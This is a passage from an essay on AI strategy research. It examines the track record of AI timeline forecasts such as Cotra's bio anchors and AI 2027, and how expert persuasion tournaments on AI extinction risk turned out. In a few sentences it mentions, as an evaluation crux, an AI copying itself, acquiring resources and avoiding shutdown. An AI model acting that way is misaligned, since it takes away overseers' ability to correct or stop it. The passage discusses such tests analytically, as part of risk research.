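His own advice is to gather several options that all look competitive and choose the one that suits you best. He thinks estimates of impact eventually become too noisy to help. This is good advice for someone with three promising job offers, but a foundation with $100 million cannot choose by personal fit. Even the job seeker relies on whoever decided which options were competitive.

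Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that any particular project has barely more than a 50% chance of doing good when measured over billions of years. Alignment research, for example, might give people false confidence, or help a small group control AI and seize power. Wiblin suggested that the odds of doing good over the next few decades are about 60 to 40, and Karnofsky agreed that a narrower aim makes that much confidence more reasonable.

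Karnofsky thought that greatly expanding the field would still probably do good, because random errors tend to cancel out. If each project independently has a 51 per cent chance of doing one unit of good and a 49 per cent chance of doing one unit of harm, 1,000 projects have about a 73 per cent chance of doing more good than harm, and 10,000 have about a 98 per cent chance. But if each pair of projects has a correlation of only 0.01, the chance for 10,000 projects falls to about 58 per cent, and adding more barely raises it. Projects might be correlated because they rely on the same assumption, such as that a rogue AI is a greater danger than a human dictator with an obedient one. If hundreds of projects share an assumption, checking it could be worth more than starting another hundred projects.

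Muehlhauser agrees with Karnofsky and Green-Lowe that most newcomers should do something other than big-picture strategy research. But in 2021 he thought clarity about goals was mostly out of reach, whereas Green-Lowe thinks there is already enough. Green-Lowe cites Muehlhauser's posts from 2021 and 2023 and argues that by 2025 there was no longer any good reason to be tentative about most AI governance policies. Karnofsky shares more of Muehlhauser's doubt but believes people can do useful work despite it.

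Which of them is right depends partly on the proposal. A law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies would probably do little harm no matter which of the veterans Muehlhauser consulted is right, so Green-Lowe doesn't need to wait for them to agree. But strict licensing would probably slow AI development, and the veterans disagreed about whether slower progress is safer.

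## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Muehlhauser and Green-Lowe disagree partly about how often researchers are right about the future of AI. Strategic recommendations are harder to check than weather forecasts, but many depend on predictions for specific dates, and some of those predictions can now be checked because their dates have passed.

### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

Few people have carefully checked old long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of forecasts covering at least ten years. He found only a few, all flawed, and commissioned another, but still learned little.

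Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, someone predicted that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a computer that excels at chess and can do nothing else would count. Other forecasters were precise, such as the one who predicted in 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, but they hardly ever stated how sure they were. Getting half of their predictions right would be a good result if they had given each one a 50 per cent chance, but a poor result if they had given each one 90 per cent. Most studies also didn't compare the forecasters with a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy.

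Better evidence has since come from forecasts about world politics that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the analysis, and the researchers thank Muehlhauser for prodding them to do it.

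In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list and also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change. The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't.

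On nuclear weapons, specialists' scores averaged 0.034 and the other participants' averaged 0.057. Only 10 of the 126 combinations of candidate and period ended in a declaration, so someone who always answered "no chance" would have scored about 0.08. When specialists put the chance above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. According to a related article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the specialists' advantage grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

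Specialists had no advantage on the border questions. They averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. So expert knowledge can help with a 25-year forecast, but only on some subjects. AI strategists need to forecast both what a technology will make possible and how states will respond, and forecasting how states will respond may be more like the border questions.

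Tetlock and colleagues warn against concluding much from this result. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as calm. The study included only 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country.

The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war. On average, specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11 per cent, and the others put it at 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Had a nuclear war broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. A single event can reverse the ranking of forecasters when a catastrophe happens once or never, as would be true of forecasts that AI will cause human extinction.

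### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. She used "biological anchors", which are guesses, based on biology, at how much computation developers would need to train such a system. One anchor started from the computation a human brain performs, and another from all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra took a weighted average of several anchors, then estimated how fast the computation available to developers was growing and when it would be enough. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

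Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's report in early 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought she had been right about the hardest part, that AI would improve mainly because companies used more computation and used it more efficiently. But by then most forecasters in the debate expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so her date looked about twenty years too late.

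Alexander traced most of the error to a single number, the rate at which algorithms would improve. He relied on John Crox's comparison of a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's estimates for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. But they assumed that better algorithms would let developers do about 30 per cent more with each unit of computation every year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200 per cent. Because of this and some smaller errors, they expected "effective compute", computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

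Alexander says the model has to cross roughly twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. By a simplified calculation, this takes 12 / log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years, at 3.6-fold growth a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. Correcting only the figure for algorithms reduces the time to about 13 years, so that figure accounts for nearly all of the difference. When Crox put Epoch AI's estimates into Davidson's model, the model's central date moved from 2043 to 2030.

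Cotra had based the number mainly on one study of image-recognition systems, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 68 per cent a year. She lowered the figure because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on anything as broad as transformative AI. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest gains. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model, and at least one critic noticed this at the time.

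The report's range was also too narrow, giving less than a 10 per cent chance to a date as early as the typical forecast in 2026. A funder who trusted it in 2020 would have seen little reason to prepare for the next ten years, and could easily have favoured projects that take twenty years to produce results.

Still, Alexander was comparing one forecast with newer forecasts, since nobody has yet built the system whose arrival Cotra tried to predict. A reader of Astral Codex Ten also doubted that one bad number was to blame, and suggested that social pressure may have shaped the conclusion. If so, a better figure for algorithms might have led Cotra to change another assumption until the date sounded reasonable again. We can't tell from the published report whether this happened, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat a detailed model as independent of its author's expectations.

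Cotra has since revised her view several times. In 2022 she moved her central date to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to do most of the work of AI research would be enough to transform the world, even if it could not yet do other kinds of science. The new date is therefore for a slightly different event.

Her forecasts for single years have been both too high and too low. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she scored the predictions she had made in December 2024 for the end of 2025. She had somewhat overestimated test scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. In January 2026, the best AI system could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about 5 hours. Her central guess was that this task length, which METR calls the "time horizon", would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

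In February METR, where Cotra now works, tested a new model and estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours, which it lowered to about 12 in March after correcting a bug. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative because the jump had come so soon. She guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

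She also noticed that she had extended the wrong trend. Time horizons had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, which would turn 5 hours into about 16 hours over a year. Since 2024 they had doubled about every 118 days, which would give about 43 hours. Both figures came from the same published data, which didn't show which trend would continue, so the forecast depended heavily on which one she chose.

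### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a story about AI called "What 2026 Looks Like". He started from the present and guessed what would happen one year at a time. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and found it "frighteningly accurate".

Kokotajlo predicted growing excitement and large revenues in 2023, an American attempt to restrict China's access to chips, and a shift around 2025 from making models bigger to letting them work for longer before they answer. He expected AI assistants to become important in 2026. He was too cautious in some ways. He thought hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, but he now puts the number in the billions.

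He was wrong about several other things. The chip restrictions he predicted for 2024 came in 2022, and the chip shortage he expected to ease in 2024 got worse because new factories took longer to build. He thought companies would create capable agents partly by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and web research.

Kokotajlo's largest error was about politics. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide people so deeply that liberals and conservatives in the West would use separate technology by 2026. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, but thought it possible that the propaganda was as effective as he had feared and nobody had noticed. He conceded that his predictions about chip factories couldn't be judged properly either, because they were not numerical enough. Muehlhauser found the same problems in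 forecasts from the 1960s.

The essay's reputation is also partly due to many people making predictions about AI and readers remembering the ones that came close. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews statements by named people and finds many of them false. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and a programmer had offered to bet up to $100,000 on human-level AI by the end of that year. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years, but he got many connected details right four or five years ahead, which is hard to do by luck alone.

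### AI 2027

Kokotajlo used much the same method for AI 2027, a scenario he published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company early in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the scenario their best guess in *The AI 2027 Report*. Eli Lifland, a co-author, later said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He added that so much detail made the whole story less likely to come true but gave people specific claims to check.

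Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, did this in February 2026 for the part of the scenario set in 2025.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
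| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that the quantities they measured were changing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. The percentage depends on the averaging method. Counting all 15 predictions equally, 7 of which were about computing power, gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gave a less flattering 58 to 66 per cent. They published a spreadsheet of the results, so readers can recalculate the average.

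If events move at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become about 32, and the events of its decisive year run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved those events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grade covers less than a year of the story, the least surprising part. A forecaster could be right about coding scores in 2025 but wrong that automated coding leads to superintelligence within months. One reader pointed out that software engineering involves much more than completing separate coding tasks, so steady progress on those tasks may not show when AI will be able to replace engineers.

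The underlying model has had problems too. A graph that accompanied the scenario contained an error. METR's time horizons grew at 0.66 times the rate shown by the line on that graph, but at 1.04 times the rate shown by a central line from the model itself. Growth was therefore either well below the forecast or very close to it, depending on which line is used as the prediction. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033 after corrections to the model.

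Another weak point is "uplift", meaning how much AI tools speed up AI research. Uplift matters a great deal to the scenario, because its dramatic events in 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development. The AI Futures Project admits that its estimate for early 2025 was too high, and says that it published before METR found that experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use AI tools. In a different setting, Anthropic staff told the company that AI roughly doubled their coding speed. Evidence this poor can make even a claim about present abilities hard to score. In a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that the low score for uplift mostly reflected a changed view of its starting level, not of how fast it was growing.

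*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by an outside critic of the scenario, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way and nothing particularly frightening will have happened. This is more useful than simply calling the scenario implausible, because both sides' conflicting predictions can be checked against the same events. That comparison will be better evidence than either side's assessment of its own forecasts.

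Since publication, the forecasters have lengthened their timelines, during 2025, and then shortened them. Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, and the project's next update brought the dates slightly closer again. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but a change of more than a year within one quarter is awkward for anyone planning a three-year project around the date.

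### What groups of forecasters expected

Asking many people does not remove these errors if they all rely on similar information. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, and it reached 81. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Cotra made both mistakes too, and AI 2027 overestimated the coding score and slightly underestimated revenue.

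Test scores and revenue are both supposed to show how capable AI is. Forecasters who were too high on one and too low on the other may have misjudged how closely the two are connected, since optimism or pessimism alone would push both forecasts in the same direction. That connection matters more than the test score to a policymaker concerned with AI's effects on jobs or security.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on AI tests. But a person can expect rapid progress on tests and still think human-level AI is far away, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters. A year of test results would do little to settle a disagreement between that person and someone who expects human-level AI soon.

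Forecasts about the largest risks cannot yet be checked against results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. The specialists were more worried, particularly about AI in the long run, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that such long-range answers are more like opinion polls than forecasts. This seems fair for the probability of extinction, where, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a good record on more common events proves little. It is less fair for questions that will be settled in the next few years.

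Most of the best-known assessments of AI forecasts come from people with a stake in the forecasts. Cotra scored her own predictions, partly with measurements from her employer. Kokotajlo helped to assess both of his scenarios. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "got it all right" before listing exceptions, and the new scenario he was introducing was one the two had written together. All of them admitted to mistakes, which counts in their favour. But people who make a forecast also tend to choose which parts of it matter, and an opponent might have given more weight to the failed predictions about politics.

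### From predicting AI to recommending policy

People can show that a forecast of what AI will be able to do by 2027 was wrong, but they can almost never show this for a claim that a policy lowers the risk of catastrophe, because nobody sees what would have happened without the policy. Even the absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the policy helped. Suppose a policy either lowers a 10 per cent risk to 8 per cent or raises it to 12 per cent, and an observer thinks the two are equally likely. If no catastrophe follows, the observer should raise the chance that the policy helped from 50 per cent to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.88), or about 51 per cent.

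A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* saw a similar gap within the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo could check coding scores and revenue, but not whether a model was really aligned, because there is no agreed way to measure alignment yet. A strategist deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know about alignment at least as much as about coding ability.

Good capability forecasts still support part of a strategic argument. Someone who recommends a slowdown usually has to be right about when dangerous systems will arrive, how companies and governments will react to the policy, and whether the delay will make those systems safer. Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to take him seriously on the first point. It is a weaker reason on the second, given what he expected of politics, and provides almost no evidence on the third. Cotra's report did not model outside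 events that might halt AI research, so it could have been perfectly accurate without giving a government any information about the effects of stopping.

A poor forecasting record may be more informative than a good one. A plan that depends on AI remaining weak until 2050 will fail if AI becomes powerful in 2030, whatever the plan's other merits, though a plan based on the right date might still do harm. Funders can therefore use forecasting records to rule out some advice, but they need other evidence to choose among advisers who have been about equally accurate.

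Tetlock and colleagues propose a way to get some of that evidence. People from opposing schools of thought would agree in advance on questions that divide them, and on how far each side should change its mind after each possible answer. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown could do this with a licensing law. They might predict how many developers will move abroad within two years, or whether companies will spend the extra time on safety tests. The results would show which side understood better how companies respond to the law, but not whether the law had lowered the risk of catastrophe.

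## Whether arguments change the minds of experts and officials

Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute have already tried his suggestion that opponents should agree beforehand on what would change their minds. In two projects on AI risk in 2022 and 2023, people who disagreed about the danger spent weeks or months discussing it. The results bear on Muehlhauser's second condition, that strategy research has to convince people as well as be right. Neither project tested officials, so evidence about them has to come from other subjects.

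### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, according to a summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. They first made forecasts in private, then joined teams to discuss the questions and explain their forecasts in writing.

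In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and promised between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the prizes in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the organisers paid the winners in cash. They also set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, when the answers to some shorter-range questions would be known. The longest-range questions ran to 2100, too late to pay bonuses based on the outcomes, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

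In the first, private round, the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5 per cent. By the end, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. The gap had narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. The superforecasters' own estimate fell slightly, so there is no sign that the experts' warnings made them more worried.

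Karger doubts that persuasion explains much of even the experts' change. Public attention to AI safety was growing at the time, which may have made some of them less worried. The change is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are treated as independent, but the forecasters had been talking to one another for months.

Dropout from the tournament could also have affected the figures. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave the dropout rates as 51 per cent for experts and 19 per cent for superforecasters. Suppose five experts start at 1, 3, 6, 10 and 20 per cent, with a median of 6. If the two most worried leave, the median falls to 3 although nobody has changed their mind. Karger called dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief, though he thought the people who left would mostly not have changed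 their views much if they had stayed. The announcement summed up the result as "Few minds were changed", even among the most active participants.

Karger read many of the discussions as they happened. In some, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and they made no further progress. Others went better, usually when someone revised a forecast after another person pointed out a fact they had overlooked. This kind of correction is easier on questions about next year's test scores than on questions about extinction, where people often know the same facts but weigh them differently.

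Several participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One had good experiences of changing their mind in conversation, but had perhaps never done so in a comment thread where people reply at different times. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. That participant's team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and one early forecast on pandemics had taken about 90 minutes.

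Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, particularly on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone can sensibly expect a danger to arrive in 2060 and nothing unusual to happen before 2025.

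The experts were not a random sample either. About 42 per cent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that another commenter quoted. Part of the disagreement may therefore have been between intellectual communities, and AI specialists outside effective altruism might have responded differently to the same arguments.

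### What the estimates measure

People can also change the probability they state without changing their minds. In a separate survey by the institute, several hundred members of the public gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When the researchers asked them again, this time showing them a list of known low probabilities, such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike, the median answer fell to 1 in 30 million.

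People had heard no argument about AI between giving the two answers. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left, perhaps to indicate that they thought the risk was very small. Karger's team had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers. But if the wording of a question can change an answer by a factor of 600,000, a shift from 6 to 3 per cent is hard to interpret.

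The groups were much closer on what to do about the risk, which may matter more to a funder. When the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among the main dangers to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. The organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody yet spent anything on these dangers. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second on this question. Their answers probably differed because they thought AI deserved less in total than nuclear risk but was receiving too little at the time.

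So a foundation that wanted both groups to support more AI safety research did not need them to agree on the probability of extinction. Karger suspected that they would also agree on some policies, such as making AI developers liable for harm, though the tournament did not test this. The agreement on spending doesn't extend to slowing AI development. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.38 per cent may pay for more safety research and still refuse to give up years of medical progress for a small reduction in that risk.

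### Pairing the worried with the sceptical

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive discussion with fewer people. It described the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, later published in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). An adversarial collaboration is a study that people with opposing views carry out together. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

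Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. The question covered extinction as well as a collapse from which humanity would not recover, such as a population that stays below one million for at least a million years.

The worried group's median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said the arguments were not why they changed their estimates. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so the Forecasting Research Institute thought misunderstanding or lack of effort was unlikely to explain their disagreement.

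This also weakens the complaint about comment threads but doesn't fully answer it, because these participants did not meet in person. The organisers had also picked people who disagreed strongly, and they are harder to persuade than undecided readers. But the participants were patient and attentive, and a minister is unlikely to spend 31 hours on a strategy paper.

The participants mainly looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of the long-run risk. One of the best was whether METR, or a group like it, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

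The effect is small partly because the sceptics thought a positive finding so unlikely. According to Karger, they gave it about a 1 per cent chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent if it happened. Their present estimate should be the average of the two estimates they might end up with, so if x is their estimate after a negative result,

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × x = 0.1, which makes x about 0.09 per cent.

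The sceptics therefore expected their views to change very little, even though a positive finding would make them ten times as worried. For someone who thinks they have badly underestimated the chance of that finding, this is one of the most useful questions to study, though a funder could easily dismiss it as uninformative because the sceptics expected so little change.

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried participants would respond most to news about alignment and alignment research, and would also revise their estimates a good deal if great powers went to war. Sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and about AI systems harmfully seeking power. Research that answered one group's doubts might therefore not persuade the other. Learning whether AI would progress rapidly in many capabilities, or have large economic effects within a few years, would change neither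 group's estimates much, although people often argue about these questions.

The two groups' long-run forecasts were similar, and they disagreed largely about timing. Both put the chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90 per cent. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in wellbeing, and the worried group saw a 40 per cent chance. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

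The two groups' dates reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would acquire dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. AI strategy research often consists of long theoretical arguments, which are the kind these sceptics distrust.

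Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the more likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, though people may also just follow their friends. Either way, a study that convinces a few respected sceptics could influence many others who never read it, even if it is wrong.

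Researchers in other fields report mixed results from this kind of project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* classified scholars' answers about whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent described some change, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Some of that last group had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held. An experiment can settle that kind of question, but the participants in the AI project could not run one to settle their disagreement about the year 2100.

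### People who have not heard the arguments

The forecasters in these projects had mostly made up their minds, but many AI experts have not had the chance to. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. Even so, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some experts evidently share the concern without knowing one of the main arguments for it, so agreement with a conclusion is poor evidence that the argument persuaded anyone.

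Newcomers do respond to arguments, at least for a while. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the views of an audience at Harvard University before and after a discussion of the subject. Among those who knew little about it beforehand, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. All the self-described experts who changed their estimates lowered them. One possible reason is that the discussion covered whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, a point that may mean more to people who know the technical debate.

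Confidence also rose, including among people whose estimates stayed the same. This is a little worrying, because a single event is unlikely to have given them much new evidence about the distant future. The audience had also chosen to come and already leaned towards taking the danger seriously. And because people answered straight after the event, we can't tell what they will think a year later.

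Many officials are probably more like the newcomers than like the superforecasters. Green-Lowe met congressional staff who lacked basic facts about AI, and a briefing could change their views quickly. But people who know little about AI are also the least able to notice a mistake in a briefing.

### Asking specialists about goals instead of risks

Rethink Priorities' survey on intermediate goals asked the same community questions closer to the decisions funders have to make. Of the 229 people who received it in October and November 2022, 107 (47 per cent) responded. The survey listed 53 possible goals and asked how respondents would feel about funding going to each. It also asked them to suggest missing goals, estimate existential risk and the dates for transformative AI, and give their "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity might manage transformative AI well.

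A policy governs how readers may share the findings, so there is no public answer to whether the respondents agreed on which goals to fund. Rethink Priorities at first gave access one by one to people who asked. By July 2023 it had opened the folder to anyone with the link, though the sharing policy still applied. It made the change partly because its view of the risks and benefits had shifted and partly because it had apparently reached the limit on how many people it could add.

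Reaching that limit suggests that many people read the survey, but it doesn't show that any of them changed a grant because of it. A single survey also can't distinguish people who were convinced by an argument from people who always held the same view. Rethink Priorities could learn more by asking the same people again after they had read one another's reasons. It would also help to know whether the 122 people who didn't reply differed from those who did, since an official who was too busy to answer may see the goals very differently from a full-time researcher.

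### Experiments with officials

Controlled studies of how officials use research mostly concern ordinary policies with measurable results. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and revised their beliefs when they saw them. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples. In another, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters.

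That is a large effect for a piece of information. But the policy was cheap, easy to stop, and supported by trials elsewhere, and a mayor could see the tax receipts within months. A study of whether to slow AI has no sample size by which officials could judge it. If officials reasonably trust larger trials more, they should also trust speculative research less, which would make the Brazilian result closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of how ministers will respond to AI strategy.

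Good evidence often fails to change practice, even when officials helped to produce it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to how they communicate with residents. The cities later adopted 27 per cent of the changes. The strength of the evidence hardly predicted adoption. Whether the city already sent the letter or message mattered most. Cities adopted 67 per cent of the changes to existing communications and 12 per cent of those that needed a new one.

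The trials were not randomly assigned to old and new communications, so other differences between them may explain part of that gap. Inertia is still a plausible explanation, and it would be a problem for AI policies that need new institutions. A licence for large training runs would need a new agency, new forms and inspectors with rare skills. Adding a question about AI to a ministry's existing security review would need much less. A strategist who wants a recommendation adopted might look for an existing procedure to attach it to, provided that the smaller change still does some good.

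*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley and colleagues, 2021) describes another experiment, in which researchers randomly chose which US congressional offices would receive help from experts on child and family policy. Those offices later reported finding research more valuable for understanding issues than the other offices did, and the bills they introduced drew on it more. The experiment did not test whether the bills were better or became law. The experts also worked with the offices on questions the staff already cared about, which an author who publishes a long report and waits for readers does not do.

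Karger doubts that a policymaker will rely on a numerical forecast from a group of strangers recruited online. Analysts who explain which mechanisms matter are easier to trust, because an official can compare the explanation with what they already know. A probability can also be a poor guide to how worried an official is. In an interview that Karger recalled, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15 per cent. That is more than twice the AI experts' first estimate in the tournament, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she was twice as worried as they were.

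### Events as evidence

In the 2023 project, three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they had done so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. They moved closer to the sceptics because they expected society to respond to more capable AI, not because they accepted the sceptics' arguments.

The same event could reasonably have made someone else more worried, since it also brought powerful AI closer. People who already have a theory about the danger will interpret the event to fit it, so people with opposing theories may each become more confident.

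The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated how quickly language models would improve, the superforecasters by more. But in the later study, many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes, meaning that their results would do little to change forecasters' views of extinction risk, so a sceptic can admit that mistake and keep the same view.

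The sceptics in the paired study generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said they would respond to real cases of dangerous behaviour that confirmed the arguments. Theorists therefore have a role even when they convince no one at the time. For example, someone had to work out that avoiding shutdown would be a warning sign before METR could test for it. Sceptics who have said in advance how much a positive result would change their minds will also find it harder to dismiss one.

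The worried group said they would become less worried if years passed and capable AI systems showed none of the predicted behaviour.

Changing someone's estimate of a risk does not necessarily change the policy they choose. A tenfold increase would raise a typical sceptic's estimate to only 1 per cent, but one participant in that group already considered 1 per cent a high risk. Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die as to a 25 per cent chance. A frightening demonstration might make people like them feel more urgency without changing which measures they support.

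## Where strategy research is said to have changed decisions

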